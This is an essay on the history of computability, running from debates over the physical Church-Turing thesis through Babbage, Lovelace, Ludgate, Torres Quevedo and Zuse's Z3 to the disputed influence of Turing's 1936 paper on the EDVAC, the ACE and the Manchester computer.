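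Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, objects that there is no last step, so the description of the steps does not determine what is on the square afterwards. Müller argues that assuming the square stays as the machine left it would also let machines compute impossible things, such as the largest whole number. Limiting the assumption to squares that stop changing seems to avoid this, since the answer square changes at most once after the first step, while a square that recorded ever larger numbers would never stop changing. The physical objection is stronger. As Hodges points out, such a machine could finish any computation in an arbitrarily short time, and nothing in known physics allows that.

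Copeland describes an imaginary machine that uses continuous quantities to determine whether two numbers are exactly equal. It adds one charge to the negative of another and tests whether anything is left over. A Turing machine can compare two computable numbers digit by digit and will eventually find any difference, but if they are equal the comparison never ends, and no other method available to a Turing machine works in every case. But Copeland's machine needs perfect precision. Chalmers argued that background noise limits the precision of any real process, so a Turing machine could do as well by working to slightly more decimal places. Copeland replied that precision might always be finite and yet have no fixed limit. This is logically possible, but nobody has shown how to exploit it. Hodges notes that gravitational waves from a distant galaxy would wipe out all but the first few decimal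 places of any measurement.

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. He called this a physical version of the Church–Turing principle. He did not think Turing's universal machine could do this, because it moves in discrete steps and classical physics is continuous, so he proposed a universal quantum computer instead. Quantum computers may be faster than Turing machines, but they compute only functions that Turing machines can also compute, so they do not refute the physical Church–Turing thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any degree of accuracy.

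Most claims about real computers do not depend on whether the physical Church-Turing thesis is true. If a device implements a finite table and gives its answers after finitely many steps, Turing's theorems apply to it, even if other physical devices could compute functions that no Turing machine can. Only claims about devices that work differently depend on the thesis.

### What Turing thought about machines in general

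Copeland argues that Turing never stated the physical thesis, though many writers have credited him with it. Turing needed a model of a human calculator because the decision problem asks for a method that people can carry out. In his 1945 design report, he described the problems his computer could solve as a subset of those open to "human clerical labour, working to fixed rules, and without understanding". In 1947 he said that machine processes and rule-of-thumb processes were the same, but he had already explained that by a machine process he meant one that his own type of machine could carry out. Copeland concludes only that no text shows Turing accepting the physical thesis, not that he rejected it.

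In *True Turing*, Daylight (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He argues that Turing was an idealist, influenced by Cambridge figures such as the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who thought that mathematical symbols could never fully describe reality. On this reading, Turing did not believe that his automatic machines covered all computation in the real world. Daylight's evidence includes the choice machines of 1936, which wait for an outside operator, and Turing's 1948 remarks about machines that constantly receive interference from their surroundings. The choice machines are weak evidence, since Turing showed in the same paper that an automatic machine could replace them in the search for proofs. The remarks about interference show that Turing was interested in machines that learn from outside, but not that he thought such machines could compute an uncomputable function.

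Müller defends the older reading, in which Church and Turing meant machines as well as people. Calculating machines had existed for centuries, and Turing's 1936 paper begins by calling a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal. Müller thinks Turing cared about the mechanical nature of the process, whoever or whatever carries it out, and finds it odd that the decision problem would be unsolvable for people but not for machines. He also relies on the 1947 remark, though Turing's explanation of "machine process" weakens that evidence. Müller's claim is narrower than the physical thesis because it covers only machines that work in discrete steps, and he accepts that continuous ones may be able to do more.

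Hodges also points to Church's 1937 review, which explained Turing's definition in terms of any computing machine that occupies a finite space and has working parts of finite size. Church can't have meant only Turing machines, because his readers had never heard of them. Turing apparently did not object, and in his doctoral thesis he described computable operations simply as those that a machine could carry out. Hodges concludes that nobody at the time thought the difference between a human calculator and an arbitrary machine mattered much.

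That makes it risky to read either thesis into a stray use of the word "machine" in the 1930s. The clearest evidence comes from a 1951 BBC talk, in which Turing said that a digital computer could imitate only machines "whose behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation". He added that, according to Eddington, quantum mechanics might make it impossible even in theory to predict the brain's behaviour. Turing did not endorse Eddington's argument, but someone who took the physical thesis for granted would have had no reason to mention the condition of predictability.

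## How far Babbage, Lovelace and Zuse got without the theory

People had views about what machines in general can do long before Turing. The most developed came from Charles Babbage, who began designing the Analytical Engine in the 1830s but never finished building it, and Ada Lovelace, who helped explain it to the public. Babbage described the engine to a group of scientists in Turin in 1840, and one of them, the military engineer Luigi Menabrea, published an account in French in 1842. Lovelace translated it and added notes about three times as long as the original, published together as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (Menabrea and Lovelace, 1843). Babbage gave his own account in a chapter of his memoirs, *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (Babbage, 1864).

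### Store, mill and cards

The Analytical Engine has two main parts. The store holds numbers on columns of wheels, with one decimal digit on each wheel, and Babbage planned a thousand columns of fifty digits each. The mill takes two numbers from the store, adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides them, and sends the result back. Babbage expected the mill to do sixty additions, or one multiplication of two fifty-digit numbers, in a minute.

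Punched cards control the engine, an idea Babbage took from the Jacquard loom. An operation card sets the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide. Each operation also needs three variable cards, two for the columns that supply the numbers and one for the column that receives the result. To work out (*a* + *b*) × *c*, someone could put the three numbers on columns 0, 1 and 2.

| Operation card | Variable cards | If the numbers are 2, 3 and 4 |
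| --- | --- | --- |
| add | columns 0 and 1, result to column 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| multiply | columns 3 and 2, result to column 4 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

The same cards work for any other three numbers, so Babbage expected the engine to have "a library of its own", with one set of cards for each formula. He wrote that once a set is in place, the engine is "special for that particular formula".

Mossotti, a professor in Turin, accepted that machinery could do arithmetic and even algebra. But he could not see how a machine could perform the "act of judgment" needed when a calculation might continue in several ways and the right one depended on the results so far. Babbage answered with a method for solving equations one digit at a time. To find the square root of 1,400, for example, one works out *x*² − 1,400 for *x* = 10, 20, 30 and 40, which gives −1,300, −1,000, −500 and 200. The sign changes at 40,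 so the first digit is 3, and similar trials show that the second is 7. Whoever prepares the cards can't know in advance how many trials each digit will take.

Babbage's solution relied on two mechanisms. One detects when a number passes through zero. If the engine subtracts 511 from 423, the column shows a long row of 9s ending in 912, because the subtraction requires borrowing from a digit beyond the highest one. The attempt to borrow moves a lever, which can make any change the designer has arranged, such as moving on to the next set of cards. The other mechanism turns the cards backwards so the engine can reuse them. Babbage added that there could be any number of alternative courses, and that the choice could depend on any number of conditions.

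Lovelace's longest example combines both mechanisms to compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used throughout mathematical analysis, in which each number depends on the earlier ones. Her table uses 25 operation cards. Card 7 makes the mill subtract, and if the result is zero, the engine has finished the first number and can start on the second. Otherwise it continues. To compute the *n*th number, the engine goes through cards 13 to 23 a total of *n* − 2 times, so the same 25 cards are enough however large *n* is. A relay circuit like Shannon's, by contrast, needs more relays for longer inputs.

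Babbage recalled suggesting several examples for the notes, but said that Lovelace chose which to use. She also did the algebra for all of them except the Bernoulli numbers, which Babbage had offered to do for her. She sent his work back after finding "a grave mistake" in it.

### Babbage's finite machine

Babbage listed eight things that a fully general engine must handle without limit, including the number of digits in a number, the number of constants, the number and order of the operations, and the number of functions. Since "no finite machine can include infinity", he proposed building finite machinery and using it for an unlimited time.

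He began with long numbers. Suppose a machine can only multiply two-digit numbers and someone wants 1,234 × 5,678. Splitting each number in half gives four multiplications that the machine can do:

- 12 × 56 = 672
- 12 × 78 = 936
- 34 × 56 = 1,904
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

Adding the two middle results and shifting everything into the correct columns gives 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652, or 7,006,652. Babbage's engine could handle hundred-digit numbers in the same way. Multiplying numbers with *k* times as many digits takes about *k*² times as long, and each number occupies *k* columns, so fewer fit in the store.

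If the store is too small for all the constants, the engine can punch numbers on cards and read them back later, in whatever order the calculation requires. The number of operations is also unlimited, because people can string together as many operation cards as they like. Babbage argued that every function is only a combination of the four operations on various quantities, so two groups of cards can represent "any function whatever". He concluded that the engine met every condition for "calculations of unlimited extent".

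Babbage described his design as exchanging an infinity of space for an infinity of time, which isn't quite right. The exchange works for long multiplications until the store is full. After that the engine has to use cards, which also take up space. The design avoided the limits of a fixed memory only because its supply of cards was unlimited. It combined a finite mechanism with unlimited external storage, as Turing's 1936 machines did.

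### Lovelace on music, orders and originality

Judging by Babbage's chapter, Lovelace saw more clearly than he did that the engine could work on things other than numbers. She defined an operation as any process that changes the relation between two or more things, and thought the study of operations was a science in its own right, as logic is. The engine might therefore act on anything whose relations could be expressed as abstract operations and adapted to its notation and mechanism. If this were possible for harmony, she wrote, the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music".

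Lovelace gave no musical example, but a simple one shows what she meant. If C is 0 and each semitone adds 1, the chord C, E, G is 0, 4, 7. Adding 5 to each number gives 5, 9, 12, which are F, A and the next C. The mill does three additions, and someone who reads the columns as notes gets the same chord in a different key.

In her last note Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. It "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could not anticipate mathematical truths. Turing discussed this objection in 1950. But in the previous note Lovelace stressed that the engine could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as people knew the series of operations. She thought some results might be impossible to reach accurately without the engine. She also suggested inventing laws arbitrarily and letting the engine work out their consequences,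 though she thought this would hardly be more than "a kind of philosophical amusement".

Lovelace went on, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* inserts "only" in square brackets when quoting this sentence. The addition fits the warning around it, but without it the sentence also claims that the engine can carry out every procedure for which people can give complete orders, which comes close to saying that the engine is universal. Lovelace supported this claim with a list of the engine's powers, but did not say what counts as knowing how to order something.

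The idea of a thinking machine predates Turing's theory. Lady Byron, Lovelace's mother, called Babbage's earlier Difference Engine "the thinking machine" after the two saw a working part of it in 1833. Menabrea denied that the Analytical Engine was a thinking being. Lovelace wrote that nobody had previously proposed anything like it, any more than they had proposed a thinking or reasoning machine. In an 1844 letter, she hoped to find mathematical laws for the molecules of the brain and to leave behind "a Calculus of the Nervous System". But she compared this project with the mathematics of stars and planets, and planned to pursue it by experimenting on brains, blood and nerves. The letter, as Antikythera quotes it, does not connect the brain with the engine.

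### Which of the four claims they had

Lovelace's work clearly contains the claim that one can describe what a machine computes without describing its materials. She pointed out that an 1834 article on the Difference Engine had explained its mechanism, whereas Menabrea assumed that machinery could perform the basic operations and explained how to combine them. She also wrote that the same mathematical processes could pass through a human brain or "inanimate mechanism". Her table for the Bernoulli numbers supports the claim, since a person could follow it with pencil and paper without knowing anything about the machine's wheels.

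Babbage and Lovelace came close to claiming that one machine can do the work of all the others. The Difference Engine could only tabulate one kind of formula, up to a fixed degree of complexity. Lovelace explained that, with suitable cards, the Analytical Engine could do the same work without that limit. But she and Babbage claimed that the engine could handle every formula of analysis, not that it could do the work of every machine, and neither of them wrote about giving it a description of another machine to imitate. The cards for operations and the cards for numbers were separate, and Babbage planned for the engine to punch only numbers. Lovelace discussed numbers that stand for operations, such as exponents, but said that the engine would keep them apart from ordinary quantities.

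Babbage and Lovelace had part of the idea that calculation by rule has an exact definition. Lovelace wrote that each operation card puts the mill into a state, such as "the adding state", ready to act in a particular way on whatever numbers arrive. A set of cards specifies a calculation as exactly as one of Turing's machine tables does. But the cards define only what people can tell the Analytical Engine to do, and neither writer asked whether calculation by rule might include anything else.

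Lovelace wrote that "no finite line of demarcation" limited the Analytical Engine's powers, which need be bounded only by people's knowledge of the laws of analysis. On this view, the engine would fail to compute something only because mathematicians had not yet found out how, not because some functions are beyond every machine.

### Ludgate and Torres Quevedo

*Pre-1971 Known References to and Possible Dissemination of Ludgate's 1909 paper* (Coghlan, Buelow and Randell, 2024) lists only two published mechanical designs for a programmable computer from well before the electronic era, Babbage's and the one Percy Ludgate presented to the Royal Dublin Society in 1909 after about six years' work. *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer* (Randell, 1982) describes Babbage's engine as a direct influence on Ludgate. Ludgate said he had finished his first design before he heard of Babbage,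 and that Babbage's writings helped him later.

Ludgate's machine would have stored 192 numbers of twenty digits each in sliding shuttles. Instead of Babbage's two sets of cards, it used a single roll of perforated paper, in which each row directed one complete step, such as choosing two numbers and multiplying them. The machine could also detect an event such as a change of sign and switch to a different procedure. Babbage's mill multiplied by repeated addition, whereas Ludgate gave each digit an index number, chosen so that the sum of two index numbers identifies the product of the digits. For example, 3 and 9 have index numbers 7 and 14, which add up to 21, the index number for 27. The two machines could therefore evaluate the same formula by quite different methods.

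One feature of Ludgate's design comes close to Turing's starting point in 1936. Someone who had a series of triangles to solve, but no perforated paper for the purpose, could work through the first on a keyboard using the ordinary rule. The machine would record each step as perforations in paper, which could then direct it to solve the rest automatically. Ludgate had found a way to turn a person's calculation into a machine's instructions, but he did not ask whether this was possible for every calculation. He thought it unnecessary to prove that a machine could solve all problems that numbers can solve, citing Babbage and Lovelace. He repeated the statement in Lovelace's notes, written sixty-six years earlier, that the engine's powers had no finite limit.

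The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo had already built an automaton that played chess endgames when he wrote the 1914 essay translated as *Essays on Automatics* (Torres y Quevedo, 1982). The essay describes the usual automaton as a figure that imitates a person or animal and performs the same acts whatever happens around it. Torres Quevedo wanted machines whose acts depend on circumstances, according to any rules the builder chooses. He argued that building such machines is always possible, at least in theory, and recommended electromechanical parts as the most general method.

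The subtitle of a Spanish article, *El autómata con discernimiento de Torres Quevedo* (2003), calls Torres Quevedo's automaton an antecedent of Turing's model. The two do resemble each other, because the next act of each depends on what it finds. But the automaton's rules are built into it. Torres Quevedo claimed that for any set of rules there is a machine that follows them, whereas Babbage wanted one machine that could follow many sets of rules. Turing's universal machine connects the two ideas. To describe it, Turing had to define a set of rules, which Torres Quevedo, like Shannon in 1937, left to ordinary language.

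### Zuse's Z3

Konrad Zuse, a young civil engineer in Berlin, wanted a machine to do the long calculations that engineers did by hand. According to *Computers in Germany*, he wrote in 1937 that he had been thinking about "a mechanical brain" for about a year. He learned of Babbage when the US Patent Office rejected one of his applications after comparing it with Babbage's plans. He later said that he had not heard of Turing's 1936 paper until 1948.

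Zuse finished the Z3 in 1941. It used about 2,000 telephone relays, stored 64 numbers and did roughly one operation a second. Rojas (1996) notes that it had several features of later computers, including a memory separate from the processor and floating-point arithmetic. The Z3 read its program in order from a punched tape. Zuse used it for small test calculations on aircraft design until bombs destroyed it in 1943.

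The Z3 was less capable than Babbage's design in one respect: it had no conditional branching, so it went on to the next instruction on the tape whatever the results so far. According to *Zuse Z3*, a page on a personal website, Zuse knew that conditional programs might be useful and wrote about them, but did not need them for his own work. In 1938 he had also sketched a machine that would keep its program in memory. There is no evidence that he thought of a machine that could compute anything that any machine can compute.

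*How to make Zuse's Z3 a universal computer* (Rojas, 1998) proves that the Z3, which seems to be programmable but not universal, could imitate any Turing machine whose tape has a fixed length. The proof requires gluing the two ends of the Z3's punched tape together so that the machine repeats the same list of arithmetical operations.

The main trick replaces a choice with arithmetic. If a program should change the number *a* to *b* + *c* only in some circumstances, the Z3 can calculate *b* + *c* every time and then calculate *a* × *t* + (*b* + *c*) × (1 − *t*), where *t* is 0 if the change should happen and 1 if not. If *a* is 5 and *b* + *c* is 8, the answer is 8 when *t* is 0 and 5 when *t* is 1. The machine performs the same operations in both cases, but *b* + *c* has no effect on the answer when *t* is 1.

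The Z3 can also find *t* by arithmetic. Suppose a number *z* in memory selects which section of the program takes effect. In section 3, the machine subtracts 3 from *z* and squares the answer to get *d*, then divides *d* by *d* − 0.001. The result is exactly 0 if *z* is 3 and slightly more than 1, such as 1.001, otherwise. The Z3 then adds 65,536 and subtracts it again. It keeps only 16 binary digits after the point, too few to hold a fraction in a number this large, so the excess disappears and *t* is exactly 1.

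To imitate a Turing machine, the Z3 must also read whichever square the imitated machine has reached, but an instruction on the punched tape can only refer to a fixed place in memory. Rojas therefore gave the tape one section for each place. The Z3 reads all of them in turn and uses the same trick to keep only the number it needs. A glued tape runs forever, but the Z3 stopped whenever it met an undefined operation such as 0 ÷ 0. To make it stop when the imitated machine finished, Rojas gave that machine's final state the number 0 and had the Z3 divide 0 by the number of the current state on every round.

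Checking one place in memory this way takes about ten operations, so at one operation a second, a Z3 with 40 squares of simulated tape would need nearly seven minutes to read a single symbol. It would then have to look up what to do and write the new symbol by similar methods. Rojas called this a "terrible slowdown" and said that nobody would program the Z3 like this. In his view, the Z3 is equivalent to modern computers as an abstract model, but not as people actually used it.

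Rojas also considered the objection that a larger memory would need a longer punched tape, because each memory location needs its own section of the tape. If the tape counts as part of the processor, enlarging the memory means enlarging the processor. He replied that ordinary computers have a similar problem, since beyond a certain memory size they need longer addresses and a bigger processor to handle them. The reply is fair, but it means the Z3 is universal only for a given amount of memory, while Turing's universal machine keeps the same table however much tape it uses.

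So the Z3 was universal in this limited sense from 1941, though Zuse did not have the concept and nobody proved it until 1998. The proof depends entirely on Turing's definition, because Rojas showed that one loop of arithmetic can carry out any finite table of states and symbols.

Designers could see that branching is useful without the theory. Babbage and Ludgate both designed mechanisms for it because their calculations needed it. Zuse added circuits for conditional branching to his next machine, the Z4, when he prepared it for a Swiss university that began renting it in 1950.

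### Whether only the proof was missing

Turing wrote in 1950 that the Analytical Engine was universal. It could branch, repeat instructions and store any amount of information on cards. This might suggest that a nineteenth-century reader of Babbage and Lovelace lacked only a proof of the engine's universality.

In 1864 Babbage described Menabrea's article and Lovelace's notes as "a complete demonstration" that machinery can carry out all the operations of analysis. But nobody had said exactly what those operations included, so no argument could show that the engine covered them. Lovelace, more careful, asked whether the engine could follow analysis in its whole extent, and answered that only building and using it would satisfy everyone. But no number of successful calculations could have settled the question, whereas Turing could answer the corresponding question about a machine that nobody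 had built.

Lovelace's readers would also have lacked one of the claims themselves, that no method can decide every formula of logic. Hardy and von Neumann suspected this in the 1920s and lacked only the proof. Lovelace's readers could not have suspected it, because she had told them that the engine's powers had no limit of this kind.

By the end of the nineteenth century, a reader could have shown that Babbage's claim about "any function whatever" was false. In 1891 Georg Cantor published the diagonal argument that Turing later adapted. Each set of cards for the Analytical Engine is finite and uses finitely many kinds of card, so one could in principle list all possible sets. Cantor's argument then yields a function that differs from every function the cards can compute, so the engine cannot compute it.

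Babbage and Lovelace both died before Cantor published his diagonal argument. Applied to the Analytical Engine, the argument would have shown only that this machine cannot compute one particular function. Another machine might compute that function and fail on a different one. Using the argument to find a function that no machine can compute requires a list of all machines, and therefore a definition of a machine.

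## Whether the 1936 paper shaped the first electronic computers

Babbage, Ludgate and Zuse designed programmable machines without Turing's theory. The 1936 paper's influence on the first stored-program computers is harder to judge, because Turing designed one of them and von Neumann, who had read the paper, designed another. Historians disagree about whether the paper affected these designs and whether they would have been different without it.

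Von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, dated 30 June 1945, describes the planned successor to ENIAC. Turing's *Proposed Electronic Calculator*, which he finished by the end of that year, describes the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, for the National Physical Laboratory near London. Turing had read von Neumann's report by then and recommended reading the two together.

Haigh (2014), in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*, says historians agree that the EDVAC report inspired the first wave of modern computers. The report grew out of von Neumann's discussions with ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly. Only von Neumann's name was on it, and historians still argue about who thought of which ideas. It proposed an electronic binary machine with a far larger memory than anyone had built. ENIAC used almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, the electronic switches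 of the time, while its immediate successors could handle logically more complicated problems with only one or two thousand.

The ACE proposal contained more ideas than the EDVAC report but reached fewer people. *Turing's Zeitgeist* (Carpenter and Doran, 2014) lists 21 important ideas in the proposal, only five of which are also in the EDVAC report. The other sixteen include a library of reusable subroutines and a way for one subroutine to call another and return to the right place. But the laboratory made a limited number of copies, which had run out by 1948, and did not reprint the proposal until 1972. So if Turing's 1936 paper had a wide influence on early computers, it was probably through von Neumann.

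### Turing and the ACE

There is good evidence that Turing connected the ACE with his universal machine. In a letter of about 1946, he told the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that the two were analogous, because the ACE could model any other machine if its memory held suitable instructions. In a 1947 lecture, he said that computers like the ACE "are in fact practical versions of the universal machine". Copeland and Proudfoot quote both in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*.

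Turing's employers made the same connection. John Womersley, who hired him for the laboratory, claimed to have read the 1936 paper by 1938. Carpenter and Doran (2014) write in *John Womersley* that he toured American computing projects in early 1945 and thought the Harvard Mark I was like "Turing in hardware". That June he met Turing, showed him the EDVAC report and offered him the job. In an April 1946 note quoted by Copeland and Fan, the laboratory's director, Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, traced the new machine to Turing's paper and said that electronics had now made its principles practicable.

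All these statements are later than the design, and the finished proposal does not mention the universal machine, so they do not rule out that Turing saw the connection only afterwards. But a few pages of a draft found by Copeland show that Turing was comparing the ACE with the universal machine while he designed it. In them, he considers how to turn the 1936 arrangement into a practical machine. Corry (2017), in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, points out that Turing discusses only the time needed to reach stored data in this fragment, not the storage of instructions with the data.

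It is much less clear that Turing had wanted to build a universal machine since 1936, as Copeland and Proudfoot claim. Newman supported their view in an obituary, writing that Turing was "even then" interested in building one, but Corry notes that Newman left this out of a longer memoir a year later. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges thinks the interest may have been at the back of Turing's mind, but found "not a shred of direct evidence" for it.

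Before the war Turing worked on two calculating devices, and neither used the idea of a universal machine. The first, in 1937, was an electric multiplier for binary numbers, built from relays and intended for enciphering messages. The second, in 1939, was meant to find approximate values of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. This meant adding many waves of different frequencies. A machine in Liverpool already did this to predict tides. Each of its wheels moved up and down like one wave, and a metal tape running over all the wheels added their movements. Turing planned a similar machine and cut some of its gear wheels before the war interrupted him.

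Turing had an alternative to building the second device. The Oxford mathematician Edward Titchmarsh had recently done similar calculations with a team of people using desk calculators and punched-card machines. Each person followed fixed rules, much like the model in Turing's 1936 paper. Turing instead chose a machine so specialised that he couldn't think of any use for it except the zeta function. Corry concludes that Turing was not considering a physical universal machine in 1939. This seems right, but it doesn't establish what he was considering in 1945. In 1950 he returned to the zeta function and wrote a program for the Manchester computer.

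In the meantime Turing had worked at Bletchley Park. In *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Hodges argues that Turing saw many special machines at work on different tasks there and realised that programs for a single machine could replace them all. He would have known this in principle from his 1936 theorem, and wartime electronics made it practical. But the same experience could suggest a general-purpose machine to someone who had never heard of the theorem. In *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* (1972), Randell quotes an unnamed colleague of Turing's who said that they first needed fast special-purpose devices, and that the variety of the work and the need to deal quickly with new problems then led them to the idea of programmable equipment.

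### Newman, Flowers and the Manchester computer

Newman also worked at Bletchley Park, where he oversaw the design of Colossus. In 1943 he told its engineer, Thomas Flowers, to read Turing's paper, according to Copeland and Fan, who rely on a 1996 interview with Flowers. But Flowers still used switches and plugs to set up the machine, a method he already knew and that was enough for Colossus's narrow job.

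The paper may have had more effect through Newman's own plans. In February 1946 he wrote to von Neumann that he had decided about eighteen months earlier to start a computing group after the war. That would be around August 1944, well before the EDVAC report. He gave his interest in electronic devices as the reason and did not mention the universal machine, but his wartime colleague Jack Good later wrote that Turing's paper had inspired Newman.

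Newman's group built the Manchester Baby, the first stored-program computer to run. The engineer Frederic Williams told Randell that he first learned how a computer was organised from a few lectures by Newman. Newman explained that each number had an address, like a house, and that the machine brought numbers one at a time to a place where it added them up. The machine worked through a stored list of instructions in order, unless a test on the sign of a number sent it to another part of the list. Williams thought this might have come from America, but if so "it was pure Babbage anyway". The addresses and the running total are in the EDVAC report but not in Turing's paper, so Newman probably took the machine's organisation from the Americans, whatever first interested him in building one.

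### What von Neumann took from Turing

Von Neumann had plenty of chances to learn about the universal machine. He met Turing in Cambridge in 1935, and both were in Princeton from 1936 to 1938, when von Neumann offered him a job as his assistant. But when von Neumann recommended Turing for a fellowship in 1937, he praised Turing's work in two other branches of mathematics and did not mention computable numbers. Von Neumann had given up logic after Gödel's results. Turing's paper also attracted little attention from others in Princeton. Few people came to his talk on it, and only two readers asked for copies.

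The strongest testimony that von Neumann later valued the paper comes from the physicist Stanley Frankel, who worked with him at Los Alamos on calculations for the atomic bomb. Frankel wrote to Randell in 1972 that von Neumann knew of the paper's fundamental importance "in or about 1943 or '44" and urged Frankel to study it. According to Frankel, von Neumann stressed that "the fundamental conception is owing to Turing", except for what Babbage, Lovelace and others had anticipated. Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer of von Neumann's postwar computer at Princeton, also remembered von Neumann telling him to read the paper. Bigelow called the universal machine "the germinal idea".

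Von Neumann's lecture on the universal machine is better evidence because it dates from the 1940s. Priestley found it among the papers of Herman Goldstine, von Neumann's collaborator. In the lecture, the third of three on high-speed computing, von Neumann proposed to consider "two systems of logic which could be used in building a computing machine". One was Turing's. The other, developed by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, described networks of idealised nerve cells, and von Neumann also used it to draw circuits in the EDVAC report.

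Copeland and Fan read the lecture as an outline of von Neumann's solution to the problem of control, which was how to make an electronic machine perform the right operations in the right order. Turing's universal machine has a fixed mechanism that can carry out any instructions on its tape, and von Neumann could build such a mechanism from circuits that acted like the idealised nerve cells. They find the same arrangement in the EDVAC report, which separates the instructions for a particular problem from the control unit that carries them out, "no matter what they are".

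Haigh and Priestley think von Neumann used the universal machine only to introduce the subject. He spent more than twice as much of the lecture on nerve cells as on the machine, and he broke off before explaining control. He also warned that the comparison with real machines fails, because "one cannot wait for the machine to go all eternity". He did not mention Turing in the EDVAC report, which does cite McCulloch and Pitts, or in his letters asking for support to build similar computers.

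The separation of instructions from control is weak evidence of Turing's influence, because the Analytical Engine, with its cards and mill, already had it. Also, by 1945 von Neumann knew several machines that read their instructions from paper tape.

The clearest sign of the theory in von Neumann's design work is in a 1946 report he wrote with Goldstine and Arthur Burks. They said it was easy to see "by formal-logical methods" that there are codes that can direct any sequence of operations the machine can perform. Burks later explained that this referred to the work of Gödel and Turing. They added that the decisive considerations in choosing a code are practical ones, such as simple equipment and speed. So the designers knew from the theory that a suitable code existed, but the theory didn't help them choose one. Other designers had gone ahead without this assurance.

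### Haigh's "nothing"

Haigh argues that the EDVAC report would have been no different if Turing had never written his paper, except possibly in its nerve-cell notation, which came from McCulloch and Pitts, who had cited Turing.

Much of the EDVAC report has no counterpart in the 1936 paper, including addressed memory and instructions consisting of an operation code followed by addresses. Haigh notes that some writers credit Turing with the idea of a program that can rewrite itself freely. Turing did not describe this, and von Neumann expressly ruled it out. An EDVAC program could change the addresses in its instructions but not the operations.

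Howard Aiken at Harvard, George Stibitz at Bell Laboratories, and Eckert and Mauchly all began their computers without knowing of Turing's 1936 paper, as Zuse did in Berlin. Newman wrote in 1955 that the designers of the new computing machines "did not yet know of Turing's work".

Haigh's "nothing" is about what would have happened without the paper, whereas Copeland and Fan mainly argue about what von Neumann was thinking in 1944 and 1945, so both could be right. Von Neumann might have worked out the control unit with the universal machine in mind, and he might have reached the same design without Turing, from the tape-controlled machines he had visited. Daylight takes roughly this position in a 2020 reply to Haigh and Priestley. He thinks Turing's writings shaped von Neumann's approach, but sees no reason to believe that anyone needed them to arrive at stored-program computers.

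It is hard to test what von Neumann would have done without Turing's paper, because he knew it. Engineers who didn't know it provide an easier test, and their machines support Haigh's view. But none of those machines kept its program in a large electronic memory, so they don't show directly that someone would have written the EDVAC report without Turing. The best reason to think someone would have is that EDVAC's designers had a practical need for such a memory.

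### When von Neumann gave the lecture

The typescript of the lectures is undated. Haigh and Priestley are confident that it comes from the summer or autumn of 1945, after the EDVAC report. If so, it can't show von Neumann working towards the report's design. Copeland and Fan date its contents to late 1944 or early 1945, when von Neumann was working on the control unit.

Much of the argument concerns a diagram in the lecture of a circuit for adding binary numbers. Haigh and Priestley noticed that it resembles a sketch that Goldstine sent von Neumann on 15 May 1945, and that it has arrowheads, which Goldstine had suggested in his letter. Copeland and Fan reply that the two circuits work differently and that Goldstine's contains errors that would stop it from adding. The arrowheads also differ in meaning, since Goldstine wanted them to show a signal's direction, while those in the lecture mark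 signals that switch a cell on rather than off.

Copeland and Fan also found the lecture's circuit in pencilled notes by von Neumann. An earlier page of these notes is dated 2 December 1944. According to Burks's minutes of a meeting on 23 March 1945, von Neumann suggested adders that fit the ones in the notes.

This removes the main reasons for a late date, but it doesn't establish an early one, because von Neumann could have used an old circuit in a later lecture. He did reuse material. The engineer Calvin Mooers wrote in his notebook that von Neumann reviewed the work of Turing and Pitts at a meeting in October 1945. A dated programme for the lectures, or a letter from someone who heard them, would settle the date.

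The date matters less than the long argument over it suggests, because Haigh and Priestley also think von Neumann almost certainly knew Turing's paper before he began the EDVAC report. In February 1945 he told Goldstine that he was still working on the control unit, and his notes from that work would be more informative than the date. If they referred to the universal machine, they would show that he used it in the design, which even an early lecture would not prove.

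### How far to trust the recollections

Frankel wrote nearly thirty years after the event, and Flowers gave his interview more than fifty years after Newman's advice. In *A Turing Tale*, Daylight (2014) warns that such witnesses had taken part in a famous success story and were hardly better placed than people today to know what von Neumann had in mind.

One story in Randell's paper shows how such recollections can go wrong. In 1959 Lord Halsbury, a British official involved in computer development, described a wartime meeting of Turing and von Neumann as one of the most important events in the history of the computer. When Randell asked about it, Halsbury could not remember where he had heard this, and thought both men had been working on the atomic bomb. Copeland and Fan later showed that Turing and von Neumann had offices in the same Navy building in Washington in late 1942, but found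 no firm evidence that they met.

Burks gave evidence on both sides of this question. In an interview of about 1977 he said that ENIAC's organisation puzzled von Neumann because von Neumann came to computers from logic and "a knowledge of Turing machines". Many years later he wrote that Turing's work had "absolutely no influence on the design of the Von Neumann Machine". Both statements can be true if von Neumann knew the theory but did not use it in the design.

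Frankel's recollection still has some value as evidence, because he had no obvious reason to credit Turing and the lecture confirms that von Neumann understood and admired the paper. But the lecture doesn't confirm the date of 1943 or 1944, or that von Neumann called the computer's fundamental conception Turing's. A letter from von Neumann to Frankel would settle both points, and a wartime request for the paper at Los Alamos would settle the date. Records of this kind exist elsewhere. Mooers noted the paper's details in October 1945 and then ordered a copy from his library, and a letter by Goldstine shows that he had read it by 8 January 1946.

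### A logical idea or a better memory

Copeland and Proudfoot regard the stored program as Turing's idea, which engineers later put into electronic form. In their account, Eckert described a new kind of memory and von Neumann saw that it could make the universal machine real. Martin Davis also treats the universal machine as the crucial advance behind the computer. Haigh gives at least as much weight to engineering and says the computer projects of the late 1940s succeeded or failed depending mainly on whether they could make large, fast memories work.

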